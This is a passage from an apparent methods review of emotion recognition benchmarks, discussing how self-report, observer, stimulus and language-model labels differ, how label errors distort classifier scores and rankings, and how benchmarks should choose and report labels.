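Three emotion experts then judged 213 posts for which GPT-4o and the author had named clearly different emotions. The experts did not know which word was whose. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the author's for 89. They rated both equally good for five and reached no majority on the other 22. Agreement among the experts was low (kappa = 0.21).

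So if the experts had supplied the ground truth, nearly half of these errors would have counted as correct. The experts were judging which word best suited the text, but the author knew things that the post left out. The model's word can therefore suit the text better even when the author's word correctly names the feeling.

### What evaluators prefer

The same problem affects a widely used argument for language models as annotators. In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024) took 990 texts, drawn from three datasets, that GPT-4 had labelled differently from the human annotators. They showed both sets of labels to 59 evaluators without revealing the source, and the evaluators preferred GPT-4's labels 62% of the time. Niu and colleagues conclude that scoring language models against human labels underestimates the models.

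The human labels in two of the datasets came from crowd workers, some of whom were probably careless. In the third, ISEAR, contributors described occasions when they had felt a particular emotion, so the "human" label is the writer's own. As with the Reddit posts, outsiders still found the model's label more convincing than the writer's, preferring GPT-4's in 60.7% of their votes on ISEAR.

GPT-4's differences from the writers were also lopsided. It labelled 260 of the ISEAR texts "sadness" when the writer's label was "anger", and only 27 the other way round. A researcher who used it to replace self-report would conclude that people are sadder and less angry than they say they are. GPT-4 also replaced "anger" with "sadness" more often than the reverse on a dataset of tweets. On a dataset of online comments, the reverse was more common and the two counts were closer, so no single correction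 would work for every dataset.

### Newer models

The language models that Li, Shu and Niu's teams tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. The SemEval-2026 Task 2 competition provides a more recent test against self-report, using data from American service workers who over several years wrote answers to the question "How are you feeling?" and rated their own valence and arousal. Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026, *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*) ranked first of 25 teams with a system that used GPT-5. The system reached correlations of 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal, compared with 0.557 and 0.299 for a baseline built on BERT, an older language model.

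These correlations are encouraging, but GPT-5 did not replace self-report here, because its prompts included texts with the workers' own ratings. For workers already in the training data, these examples were their own earlier entries, and Hryhoryeva and colleagues attribute the strong arousal result largely to those workers. The texts are also unusually direct, since everyone was answering a question about their feelings. About half of the training texts were lists of feeling words, but the system did about as well on the essays alone (0.685 and 0.500), so the lists did not inflate its score.

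Dinh (2026), in *One and Only at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, used Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, without training them on the task, to forecast how the workers' ratings would change. This is harder than rating a text already written. The system did worse than those trained on the data. Its forecasts of short-term changes varied far too little, with a standard deviation of 0.41 compared with 1.73 for the real changes.

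Newer models are not necessarily much better at labelling emotions, even when judged against observers' labels. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026) tests models on sentences about two people, with five emotions to choose from for each. GPT-5.5 had the highest F1, 67.3 out of 100, but Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, scored only a point lower. The human annotators scored 93.0, but that score is inflated because the correct answers were based on their own labels. Repeating Li and colleagues' study with current models would show whether they have come any closer to matching writers' own labels.

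### Testing one model with another's labels

If researchers cannot get self-reports and use a strong language model to label the test set instead, the models being tested may make the same mistakes as the labelling model and be marked correct. Suppose 100 people write about something that made them angry, and the labelling model marks 70 of the texts "anger" and 30 "sadness". A second model that makes the same 30 mistakes scores 100%, while a third that correctly labels all 100 texts "anger" scores 70%.

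Agreement among several models is weak evidence that their labels are correct. The five models in Li and colleagues' study agreed with each other more than people did, yet their precision against the writers' own labels was only 0.38. Models trained on much of the same text can interpret it in similar ways, as human observers can.

A model can bias a test even if it only decides which examples to keep. Niu and colleagues used GPT-4 to clean GoEmotions, the dataset of online comments, by dropping every comment for which GPT-4's labels and the human labels did not overlap. They trained one copy of BERT on all 42,287 training comments and another on the 16,592 that remained. On the original test set, the copy trained on all the comments had a higher F1 (0.472 against 0.442). When they cleaned the test set in the same way, the copy trained on the cleaned data had a higher F1 (0.620 against 0.578).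 That copy also had a higher UAR on both test sets, so the cleaning may well have removed some bad labels. But it could also have removed comments that people had read correctly and GPT-4 had not, and a test set filtered by GPT-4 cannot reveal this because it leaves out such comments too.

Labels from a language model are a fair test if the aim is to copy that model, for example to get similar output from a smaller and cheaper one. They are less suitable as soft labels, which give each emotion a probability. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) tests GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller models as annotators, and concludes that they capture people's labels but not people's uncertainty. A model scored against such soft labels could lose points for correctly treating a comment as ambiguous.

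A language model can also narrow the choice and leave the decision to people. Niu and colleagues had GPT-4 remove unlikely emotions from a list of 30 before annotators saw it. The annotators took about 17 seconds per comment instead of 25. The shortened lists still contained 90% of the labels that another group had chosen from the full list, but annotators could no longer choose the other 10%. If people labelled their own posts this way, the model could remove the emotion they felt.

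## How does label error limit and distort a classifier's score?

Every source of labels produces some errors, and when a label is wrong, a classifier's correct prediction is counted as a mistake. Random label errors lower the scores of good classifiers and make their scores harder to tell apart. But if a classifier reproduces the errors in the labels, its score can exceed its true accuracy and can be higher than a better classifier's.

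### Random errors

Suppose there are two classes, fear and no fear. A classifier is right about the person's state with probability a, and a label is wrong with probability e. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, the output matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 20% of the labels in a two-class task are wrong, a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.90 scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. One with a true accuracy of 0.80 scores 0.68, and a perfect one scores only 0.80. The order is still correct, but the gap between the first two shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, because a label error rate of e multiplies every gap by 1 − 2e. With seven classes and wrong labels spread evenly over the other six, the gap would shrink only to 0.077, because the weaker classifier's mistakes would match wrong labels less often.

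Researchers who know the label error rate can calculate a classifier's true accuracy from its score, but the result is sensitive to that rate. For a score of 0.74, the true accuracy would be 0.84 if 15% of the labels are wrong, and 0.98 if 25% are.

A smaller gap also takes a larger test set to detect. Suppose the two classifiers classify the same recordings and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 26% of the recordings whatever the labels are, but the labels determine which classifier is scored as correct. The better classifier is scored as correct in 18 of every 26 disagreements if the labels are right, but in only 16 if a fifth of them are wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 200 recordings with correct labels, or about 560 with the noisy ones. MAD, the EEG dataset with the 50-point gap between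 label types, has 288 recordings.

Random label errors lower UAR more when an emotion is rare. If 50 of 1,000 recordings show fear and 5% of the labels are randomly wrong, the errors remove the "fear" label from two or three of the 50 and add it to 47 or 48 of the others, so about half of all "fear" labels are wrong. A perfect classifier would match 95% of the labels overall but only half of the "fear" labels, and its UAR would be 0.75.

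### Reliability and the number of raters

For ratings of valence or arousal, the corresponding result depends on reliability, the share of the variation in a set of ratings that is not random error. Random error weakens correlations, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of labels × reliability of outputs)

A classifier that always gives the same output for the same recording has a reliability of 1, so only the labels' reliability matters. Averaging k raters who each have reliability r improves it according to the Spearman–Brown formula, used earlier for the three observers in AMIGOS:

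k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

The table applies both formulas to a classifier whose true correlation is 0.70.

| Raters averaged | Reliability of the label | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The classifier is equally good in every row, so scores from datasets with different numbers of raters are not directly comparable.

In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) used the reliability of human ratings to judge how well vision-language models, which take images and text as input, predict people's reactions to pictures. One of their datasets, LAI-GAI, has 480 AI-generated images, each rated by 50 to 70 people. When researchers split the raters into two halves, the halves' average arousal ratings correlated at 0.69. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall, reached only 0.39 for arousal, which is 56% of what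 Nowicki and colleagues treat as the human ceiling.

That ceiling is too low because it comes from comparing two half-sized groups of raters, whereas the model's score is a correlation with the average of all the raters. By the Spearman–Brown formula, doubling the number of raters increases the reliability from 0.69 to 0.82. A model that predicted the true average perfectly would score √0.82, or 0.90. If the published 0.69 already includes the Spearman–Brown correction, the limit is 0.83. Dividing the model's 0.39 by these limits to correct for noise gives 0.43 to 0.47, so unreliable ratings explain little of its poor result.

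If 0.69 is the plain correlation between halves of about 30 people, the formula also implies that two individual viewers' arousal ratings correlate at only about 0.07. Much of that disagreement may reflect real differences in how people react to the same picture. It counts as error here only because the target is the average viewer's reaction.

### When the classifier and the labels share errors

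Both formulas assume that errors are independent. Suppose 100 people each watch either a frightening clip or a harmless one, and the stimulus label is wrong for 20 of them. Model A responds to signs of fear in the viewer, and its errors are unrelated to the label errors. Model B mostly identifies which clip was shown.

| | True accuracy | Label errors it repeats (of 20) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
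| Model A | 0.90 | 2 | 0.74 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 15 | 0.90 |

Model B is right about 80 people, but five of them have wrong labels, so it gets credit for 75. It also gets credit for the 15 label errors it repeats, which brings its score to 90. With two classes, the general formula is

score = a − e + 2s

where s is the share of all recordings on which the label and the classifier are both wrong. A classifier therefore scores above its true accuracy if it repeats more than half of the label errors. A smaller overlap is enough to reverse the ranking. Model B would overtake Model A by repeating just eight of the 20 errors, compared with the four expected by chance.

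The same thing can happen with observer labels. If observers call every scowl "anger", a classifier that learns to detect scowls will score well even on people who are only concentrating. Some projects give more weight to raters who agree with the others. *The Influence of Annotation, Corpus Design, and Evaluation* reports that the RECOLA dataset of video conversations does this. The weighting reduces the influence of careless raters, and also of any rater who is right when the others are wrong.

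There is good evidence that classifiers and people find the same recordings confusing. Giordano and colleagues found that classifiers trained on Emozionalmente most often confused the same pairs of emotions as the listeners, such as fear with sadness and joy with surprise. In *When Models Disagree with the Majority*, Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2026) examined individual clips from DFEW, a dataset of short videos of faces with ten votes per clip. After training on DFEW, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL matched the majority vote on 75% of test clips. On clips where the vote was not unanimous, 69% of its errors matched the choice of at least one annotator.

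Some matches would occur by chance, because the model and the annotators both often confuse certain emotions. Pandey and colleagues therefore shuffled the model's wrong answers among clips with the same majority emotion and the same number of majority votes. The share of matches fell to 41%. Even when nine of ten annotators agreed, the model's errors matched the lone dissenter's choice 45% of the time, compared with 26% after shuffling.

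These matches lower the model's score, since the benchmark counts a minority answer as wrong. But they also suggest that whatever misleads some annotators tends to affect the model's answers in the same way. If it misleads most of the annotators, the majority label will be wrong, and the model will probably be scored as correct for giving the same label. DFEW cannot show how often this happens, because nobody recorded what the people in the clips felt.

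### Close votes

Votes are least stable on ambiguous recordings. If 60% of all listeners would hear joy in a clip and 40% surprise, a majority of five randomly chosen listeners will choose joy only 68% of the time. A classifier that correctly answers "joy" will be marked wrong on about a third of such clips.

Arbitrary tie-breaking probably explains part of a large drop in accuracy in Emozionalmente. Giordano and colleagues trained classifiers on the listeners' most common choice and broke ties by the order of the emotions in their list. The classifiers matched the resulting label on 92% of the test clips where listeners were unanimous, but on only 48% of those with a tie. Unless it learned that order, a classifier that always picked one of two tied emotions would be right about half the time, so 48% may be close to the best possible result.

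Many projects drop recordings when no emotion clearly wins the annotators' vote. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* distinguishes the majority rule, which requires more than half of the votes, from the plurality rule, which requires only more votes than any other emotion. In DFEW, 4,313 of the 16,372 clips (26%) have no majority, and the standard test excludes them. The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL had a UAR of 82% on unanimous clips but 52% on clips where the winning emotion got only six votes, so it would probably do even worse on the excluded clips. Dropping them makes the labels more reliable but the test easier than real use.

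### Scoring above human agreement

A classifier can score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other if the label combines several people's votes, though papers sometimes treat that rate as the highest possible score. Suppose listeners split 70–30 on whether each clip sounds tense or calm, and a classifier always gives the more popular answer. It would match the majority label on every clip, even though the listeners often disagree with each other.

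| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One listener with another | 58% |
| One listener with the majority of five others | 63% |
| Classifier with one listener | 70% |
| Classifier with the majority of five listeners | 84% |

The classifier scores far above the 58% agreement between listeners, although it detects nothing they miss. Its score is higher because less popular answers lower the agreement between listeners, but voting removes most of those answers from the labels. With hundreds of votes per clip, the classifier's score against the voted labels would approach 100%, though its limit against a single listener's answers would still be 70%.

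*VoiceNet* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026), a speech benchmark, shows a similar pattern. Three psychology experts judged whether a named emotion was present in each clip, and their agreement was poor (kappa = 0.09). Scoring one expert against another gave an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 0.562, and scoring one against the majority of the others gave 0.572. The best model reached 0.702 against the majority of all the experts, or 0.682 when the researchers set its decision thresholds on separate data. Schuhmann and colleagues say this does not show that the model surpassed human emotion perception.

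A rough calculation supports their caution. If experts split in the same proportion on every item and the two answers were equally common overall, an agreement of 0.562 would mean that about 68% of experts preferred the more popular answer. A model that always gave that answer would match the majority of three experts about 75% of the time. The limit is lower if some items are easier than others, but a model could plausibly score 0.70 without superhuman ability. The choice of items may also have affected the score, because an earlier classifier selected which emotion to ask about for each clip and helped balance the model's training data.

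A classifier can also outscore people because it was trained on the same kind of labels used to score it. In Emozionalmente, individual listeners identified the intended emotion 66% of the time, and the best classifier trained on intended emotions had a UAR of 0.825. The classifier had learned from 4,142 clips labelled with the emotion the actor was told to express, whereas the listeners relied on their ordinary sense of how emotions sound. Giordano and colleagues also picked the best classifier by its test score, which makes that score slightly too high.

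Another way to compare a model with people is to ask outsiders which labels they prefer. In *EmoNet-Face* (2025), two annotators compared sets of labels for 999 synthetic face images without knowing the source of each set, and they preferred the human experts' set 71% of the time. The evaluators in the study by Niu and colleagues preferred GPT-4's labels, but they saw only texts on which GPT-4 and the human annotators had disagreed, so the two results are hard to compare.

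### Estimating the real ceiling

If the label is one randomly chosen annotator's answer, a classifier does best by always giving the most popular answer. Its lowest possible error on a recording is then 1 − p, where p is the share of all potential annotators who would choose that answer. But p is hard to estimate from a few votes. With a 60–40 split, the true minimum error is 0.40. Three annotators will all agree 28% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and will otherwise split two to one, which gives 0.33. The average estimate is 0.24, which makes the task look much clearer than it is.

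Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimated the minimum possible classifier error on GoEmotions, which has about 3.4 annotators per comment. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimates ranged from 25.8% with the simplest method to 39.1% with one that corrects for the small number of votes. A widely available classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator on 38.8% of comments, so it could still improve a great deal by the lowest estimate but had already done slightly better than the theoretical best by the highest.

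Inoshita treats a result beyond the limit as a warning of a faulty estimate or leaked test labels, not as evidence of superhuman skill. Some disagreement comes from careless annotation. Removing the estimated effect of carelessness lowers the simplest method's figure to 19.7%, but it can raise the figures from methods that correct for the small number of votes. The only conclusion that held under every method was that at least about a third of the classifier's error was unavoidable. This limit applies to models that predict these annotators' labels from the text alone, not to models that identify the writer's feelings from other information.

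### What relabelling does to scores and rankings

The clearest evidence on corrected labels comes from tasks outside emotion recognition, where people can check an answer against the picture or text. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) estimates that 6% to 21% of the labels in several language datasets are wrong, and that language models may perform up to 15% better once researchers account for these errors.

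Correcting label errors sometimes hardly changes how classifiers rank. Haolin Guo examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that an earlier model could not classify, in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026). Of the images taken from the original ImageNet, 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers. Yet scoring models against corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by only 1.0 percentage point, and the top ten models moved by at most two places. Gains on some images presumably offset losses on others.

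In other cases, correcting the labels changes the ranking substantially. POPE tests whether models can tell if an object is present in a picture. According to *RePOPE* (2025), some of the models with the highest F1 scores fell to the bottom after relabelling. The errors were unevenly split between "yes" and "no" labels, so their effect on a model's score depended on how readily it answered "yes". *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) compared systems that turn questions into database queries, using a sample of the test set. The systems' rankings before and after the sample was corrected correlated only weakly, even though the uncorrected sample had preserved the ranking from the full test set.

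Evidence on label error in emotion benchmarks is harder to interpret. Ben Khalifa and colleagues counted a model's answer on their 200 relabelled MELD utterances as correct if it matched any of the four new labels or the original one. Four of their models also have scores against the original labels on the full test set.

| Model | Original label (weighted F1) | Any of five labels (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
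| LLaMA-70B | 0.628 | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.606 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.564 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.529 | 0.91 |

The order is exactly reversed, but the two columns use different measures and samples. Qwen had an F1 of exactly 0 for joy on the original labels, although it did about as well as LLaMA on most other emotions. This looks like a technical fault, such as a mismatch in emotion names. The new rule is also lenient, since a program that always answered "neutral" would be scored as correct whenever at least one of the five labels was "neutral".

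FERPlus relabels FER2013, a dataset of face images, using ten annotators per image. Comparing scores on the two would not isolate the effect of better labels, because the test images change too. According to *QCS* (2024), the usual procedure drops images that the annotators marked as unknown. A fair comparison would score the same outputs on the same recordings with the same measure, before and after relabelling. Even then, new observers could correct a careless label but not a mistake that most observers share.

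Label errors become more concentrated when researchers keep only the recordings that models get wrong, as they often do to make a harder benchmark. Suppose 10% of the labels in a two-class set of 1,000 recordings are wrong, and a classifier is actually right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the label errors. It will appear to fail on 140 recordings, but 95 of those failures (68%) will be correct answers to mislabelled recordings. Guo measured this effect in ImageNet, where 11% of the labels were wrong overall, but 61% were wrong among the images that all 66 standard classifiers got wrong. An emotion benchmark built this way could consist largely of recordings on which the classifiers were right and the labels wrong.

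## How should an emotion recognition benchmark choose and report its labels?

Papers on emotion recognition often compare accuracies from datasets whose labels record different things, which can be misleading. Guo and colleagues ran the same features and classifiers on MAD and four older EEG datasets. With three classes, a support vector machine reached an accuracy of 0.745 on SEED, which has stimulus labels, and 0.501 on the self-reported valence in DEAP. This 24-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because SEED and DEAP also differ in almost everything else, as the dataset descriptions by BCMI and Koelstra and colleagues show.

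| | SEED | DEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Emotion of the clip | Viewer's own valence rating |
| People | 15 Chinese participants | 32 participants, mostly European students |
| Stimuli | 15 film clips of about four minutes | 40 one-minute excerpts from music videos |
| Sessions | Three, about a week apart | One |
| EEG channels | 62 | 32 |
| Classes | Negative, neutral and positive, with five clips each | Low, medium and high, with sizes that depend on the cut-points |

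The choice of classes may matter most. Guo and colleagues do not give their cut-points for DEAP's ratings. If half of the ratings fell in the middle class, a program that always answered "medium" would be right half the time, as often as the classifier. On SEED, a program that always gave the same answer would be right only about a third of the time. DEAP's cut-points also put nearly identical ratings in different classes, whereas SEED's classes come from comedies, disaster films and a documentary.

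Accuracy in the same table varies just as much when the kind of label stays the same. On DEAP, it is 0.501 for valence and 0.672 for arousal, with the same people, videos and equipment. SEED-IV and MAD both use stimulus labels with four classes, but accuracy is 0.637 on SEED-IV and 0.908 on MAD, a larger gap than the one between SEED and DEAP valence.

To compare two methods, researchers should run both on the same recordings, with the same labels and the same split. To compare two kinds of label, they need recordings that have both. With any score, they should also report the score of a program that always gives the most common label.

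### Matching the label to the use

Most datasets offer little choice of label. *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference* (2025), a survey, counts 13 datasets that use only external labels and six that combine them with self-report. It recommends external labels for visible and audible expressions and for comparisons between people, and self-report for subtle or complex feelings. The advice is sensible, but the survey also calls external labels more objective, and consistent labels can still be wrong.

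The word "external" can also obscure whether raters judged the stimulus or the participants. The survey lists DEAP as a dataset with both kinds of label, but DEAP's external ratings came from volunteers who watched the candidate videos online, with 14 to 16 ratings per video. These volunteers never saw the participants, so their ratings describe the stimulus and cannot serve as observer labels.

If a laboratory wants to test whether a set of clips produces distinguishable bodily responses, the stimulus label should be primary, because the question is about the effect of the clips, and self-report should serve as a check. BCMI's *SEED-VII* dataset includes each participant's score from 0 to 1 for how successfully a clip produced its target emotion. A benchmark could report accuracy separately for high and low scores. If a classifier is equally accurate for both, it may well be responding to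 the film rather than the emotion.

For an app that monitors distress between therapy sessions, the primary label should be momentary self-report. A clinician or relative can also rate the patient's distress as a check, which is useful if the patient tends to hide it. Developers should not average the two ratings. If a patient reports distress of 8 out of 9 and the observer gives 2, the average of 5 matches neither, and the clinician may need to know about the disagreement. Developers should also report how many prompts went unanswered, since people may be least likely to answer when they feel worst.

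Other software, such as a program that copies a user's expression onto an animated character during a video call, only has to respond to what is visible. For such software, the benchmark's primary labels should come from observers who resemble the people on the call and see the same picture. Self-report on some of the recordings would show whether the developers can also claim that the software detects feelings. If its output matches observers' labels well but self-report hardly at all, they can fairly claim only that it detects whether someone looks happy.

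A benchmark with observer labels should also report what the observers saw or heard. Crowd ratings like those Jaiswal and colleagues collected were closer to self-report when raters heard a speaker's segments in order. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023) found this pattern in different recording conditions and for different interview questions.

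### Soft labels and minority votes

Training a classifier to output soft labels can preserve disagreement among raters. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* tested this on four emotions in IEMOCAP and scored the results against majority labels. Training on soft labels gave an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 0.571, compared with 0.575 for single labels. The hit rate for happiness rose from 0.45 to 0.63, but the rate for sadness fell from 0.66 to 0.53. Combining both classifiers with models of five individual raters raised the UAR to 0.615. Developers can model individual raters only if they know who gave each vote, so a dataset should release each vote with an anonymous rater number.

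The same work proposes keeping minority votes in the test set. Requiring a majority would discard 45% of the clips in the version of MSP-Podcast it used, and a plurality 20%. Its "all-inclusive rule" keeps every clip and lets several emotions be correct. For F1 scores, an emotion counts as present if its share of the votes exceeds 1 divided by the number of emotions in the dataset.

Suppose two raters choose neutral, two choose anger and one chooses sadness. With four emotions, the threshold is 0.25, so neutral and anger count but sadness, at 0.2, does not. With eight emotions, the threshold is 0.125 and all three count. The rule therefore keeps every clip but can discard minority votes. Comparing the full distributions avoids this problem, but the resulting numbers are harder to interpret.

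The table shows average F1 scores over 18 combinations of dataset and training method, with every emotion weighted equally.

| Training data | Tested on clips with a majority | Tested on all clips | Tested on clips without a plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips with a majority | 0.408 | 0.355 | 0.335 |
| Clips with a plurality | 0.419 | 0.410 | 0.395 |
| All clips | 0.405 | 0.417 | 0.402 |

Most of the improvement on the full test set came from adding clips with a plurality but no majority. Adding the remaining clips raised the full test set score by only 0.007 and lowered the score on clips with a majority by 0.014. But on MSP-Podcast, the largest of the datasets, classifiers trained with single labels scored 0.403 on the full test set without the remaining clips and 0.330 with them.

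Scores in different columns are not comparable, because a clip can have only one correct emotion in the majority column but several in the other two. This can make a harder test look easier. One classifier's F1 on MSP-Podcast was 0.232 on clips with a plurality and 0.403 on the full test set, which adds clips that divided the raters more. Benchmark designers who adopt the all-inclusive rule therefore need to rescore older methods before comparing them with new ones.

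### Soft labels without votes

Soft labels can also be made without votes. Most AffectNet images have no vote shares because only one person labelled them. *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti, 2026) instead calculates distributions from the images' valence and arousal ratings. It uses a 1977 study that gives the typical valence, arousal and dominance of 151 emotion terms. For each face, it estimates dominance, calculates how well the three values fit each emotion, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

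The method is cheap because it needs no new annotators. But in the published equations, estimated dominance depends only on valence and arousal, so two faces with the same valence and arousal get the same distribution, even if one looks angry and the other afraid. The distribution describes how much the meanings of emotion words overlap, not how much people disagree about a particular face.

Cardia Neto and colleagues checked the labels by having 22 people rate the emotions in 126 images with sliders. The average share of each emotion was similar to the calculated one. This supports the labels only weakly, because averages can match even when the distributions for individual faces are wrong.

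The researchers also trained a classifier on the new labels. Its most likely emotion matched AffectNet's original label about 42% of the time, compared with 64% for the best single-label model they list. They note that their classifier was trained for a different task, so the gap does not show that distributions are worse labels. But developers who train on distributions may give up some accuracy if their product eventually has to choose one emotion.

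### Several labels, separate targets and rankings

If each rater can choose several emotions, researchers don't have to infer mixtures from votes. In *THERADIA WoZ* (2024), a healthcare dataset, annotators could give a sequence any number of labels or none. The paper reports how often at least one, two or three of the six annotators chose each label, so readers can see how many examples would remain if more annotators had to agree.

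Letting raters choose several labels can reveal agreement that a single choice hides, as it did for the Hemingway passages, but it also increases overlap by chance. If two raters each pick one of eight emotions at random, they will agree 12.5% of the time. If each picks three, they will share at least one 82% of the time. A benchmark with several labels per item therefore needs an agreement measure that corrects for chance.

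The same format suits self-report. *Self-assessed Emotion Classification from Acoustic and Physiological Features within Small-group Conversation* allows several self-reported emotions because people often need more than one category to describe what they feel. Even a long list can lack the right word. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, participants occasionally chose "label not found" for their own messages, but the outside annotators never did.

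Researchers also need to report which answers they excluded. Li and colleagues discarded annotations that combined "neutral" with an emotion, because they took the contradiction as a sign of inattention. Some of those annotators may have meant that the emotion was weak.

When a dataset has both self-reports and observer labels, developers can keep them as separate targets and train one model to predict both, as Zhang, Essl and Mower Provost did with IEMOCAP. This requires a second set of labels for every training recording, but it lets users see when the two predictions differ.

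A correlation between the two kinds of label is not enough reason to merge them. *AMIGOS* (Miranda-Correa, Abadi and colleagues, 2017) found a significant correlation between viewers' and observers' ratings of the short clips and concluded that observers' ratings predict the viewers' state well. But a statistically significant correlation can be too weak to support that conclusion. With 640 independent recordings, a correlation of 0.08 would be significant, although one rating would explain less than 1% of the variation in the other.

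Ordinal labels record only which of two moments was more intense, so they remove differences in how people use a scale. If Ana and Ben, the invented viewers whose ratings differed by three points, had compared their four clips in pairs, they would have agreed on all six. Georgios Yannakakis and Héctor Martínez (2015) compared a ranking tool with a rating tool for labelling video and found that annotators agreed significantly more when ranking.

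Careless annotators remain unreliable even if a benchmark uses only the order of their ratings. Barthet and colleagues compared only the direction in which engagement ratings moved, and their crowd workers still disagreed. Ordinal labels also discard the level of an emotion. A rise in distress from 2 to 3 gets the same label as a rise from 7 to 8, so a monitoring app would need ratings as well. Comparing every pair takes time, since 40 clips make 780 pairs.

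### The threshold in CMU-MOSEI

Researchers often reduce detailed emotion ratings to "present" or "absent". CMU-MOSEI contains more than 22,000 video segments of people speaking on YouTube, and three annotators rated six emotions in each segment from 0 (none) to 3 (extreme). Researchers usually count an emotion as present if its average rating is above 0, so one annotator's low rating is enough even if the other two chose 0.

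Palotti, Narula and colleagues looked for a better threshold in *Analysis of Emotion Annotation Strength Improves Generalization in Speech Emotion Recognition Models* (2023). Three of the researchers rated a random 1% of the segments by ear. Their labels agreed most with the original ones at a threshold of 0.23, with an average kappa of 0.31. At this threshold, "a little" from two annotators or "moderate" from one is no longer enough.

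They then trained the same model with each threshold and reported that the higher one raised weighted F1 by an average of 7 percentage points over six tests, though the tests differ in an important way.

| Test labels | Weighted F1, trained at 0.01 | Weighted F1, trained at 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI, threshold 0.01 | 75.5 | 76.4 |
| CMU-MOSEI, threshold 0.23 | 81.3 | 89.9 |
| CMU-MOSEI, threshold 0.40 | 82.6 | 92.2 |
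| Aff-Wild2 | 80.8 | 89.2 |
| CREMA-D | 69.4 | 78.8 |
| RAVDESS | 72.7 | 78.0 |

Weighted F1 hardly changed on CMU-MOSEI's usual labels, but macro F1, which gives presence and absence equal weight, fell from 59.7 to 53.4. The larger gains on CMU-MOSEI appear only when the test labels also use a higher threshold.

Weighted F1 can be misleading here because it gives more weight to the more common label, which is usually "absent". A program that never detects an emotion scores 0.71 if the emotion is present in 20% of recordings and 0.93 if it is present in 5%. Raising the threshold for labelling an emotion "present" makes that label rarer, so it can raise this program's score.

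The gains on the other three datasets are better evidence, because their labels did not change. Macro F1 also rose on all three (from 53.0 to 58.5 on CREMA-D, for example), but the confidence intervals were wide. The new threshold may well help a model trained on CMU-MOSEI work on other datasets, but Palotti and colleagues did not show that it improves results on the original task.

Choosing a different threshold cannot make labels reliable when annotators barely agree on them. Among the original annotators, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 for happiness but 0.02 for fear. A benchmark should therefore report annotator agreement for each emotion, release the unrounded ratings and compare training thresholds on the same test labels.

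### Benchmarks for multimodal language models

Benchmarks for language models that take video, sound and text often reuse older datasets and their labels. *EmoBench-M* (He Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes RAVDESS, which is labelled with the emotion the actor was told to perform, and MELD, which is labelled by observers. *MER-UniBench*, which Zheng Lian and colleagues introduced in 2025 with their model AffectGPT, combines nine datasets, including IEMOCAP, MELD and CMU-MOSEI, and relies on observers' labels.

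Both benchmarks name their source datasets, so with some work readers can trace where the labels came from. But an average over several datasets hides the differences between them. A model could score higher on RAVDESS by learning how actors exaggerate anger and lower on MELD by misreading sarcasm, and its average might not change. Neither score would measure how well the model recognises what people feel.

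In other benchmarks, it is easier to tell what the labels measure. *EmoNet-Face* uses experts' labels for synthetic faces. These labels can only record perceived emotion, because no real person is feeling anything. *CAREBench* uses self-reports, and the image ratings that Nowicki and colleagues used describe viewers' reactions, not what someone in the picture feels.

The wording of the prompt also matters when testing a language model. If the prompt asks what the customer who typed "thanks so much!" feels, the model may correctly answer "relief" and be marked wrong because observers labeled the message "gratitude". Asking "Which emotion would most readers see in this message?" would match the label. A benchmark with self-reports should ask what the person felt, and one with acted recordings should ask which emotion the actor was trying to convey.

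### A worked reporting template

The example below uses the short clips in AMIGOS, with felt arousal as the target. The scores are from Yang and Lee's comparison of the three kinds of label, and the recording details are from Miranda-Correa and colleagues.

| Item | Entry for AMIGOS |
|---|---|
| Target | Whether a viewer felt high or low arousal during a film clip |
| Primary label | Self-report, given directly after each clip |
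| Observer label | Arousal ratings that three annotators made later from recordings of the viewers |
| Stimulus label | High or low arousal, assigned to each clip before the experiment; for 12 of the 16 clips, based on ratings by 72 volunteers |
| Raters per recording | One for self-report, three for the observer label |
| Reliability | Self-report: unknown, because each viewer rated each clip once. Observers: give Krippendorff's alpha for the ratings and again for the high and low classes |
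| Threshold | Each person's own mean for self-reports and observer ratings; add results for a shared threshold |
| Split | Test people left out of training, but test clips included; add a test on new clips |
| Baseline | UAR of 0.5 for guessing |
| Score on self-report | UAR of 0.587 |
| Score on observer label | UAR of 0.690 |
| Score on stimulus label | UAR of 0.650 |

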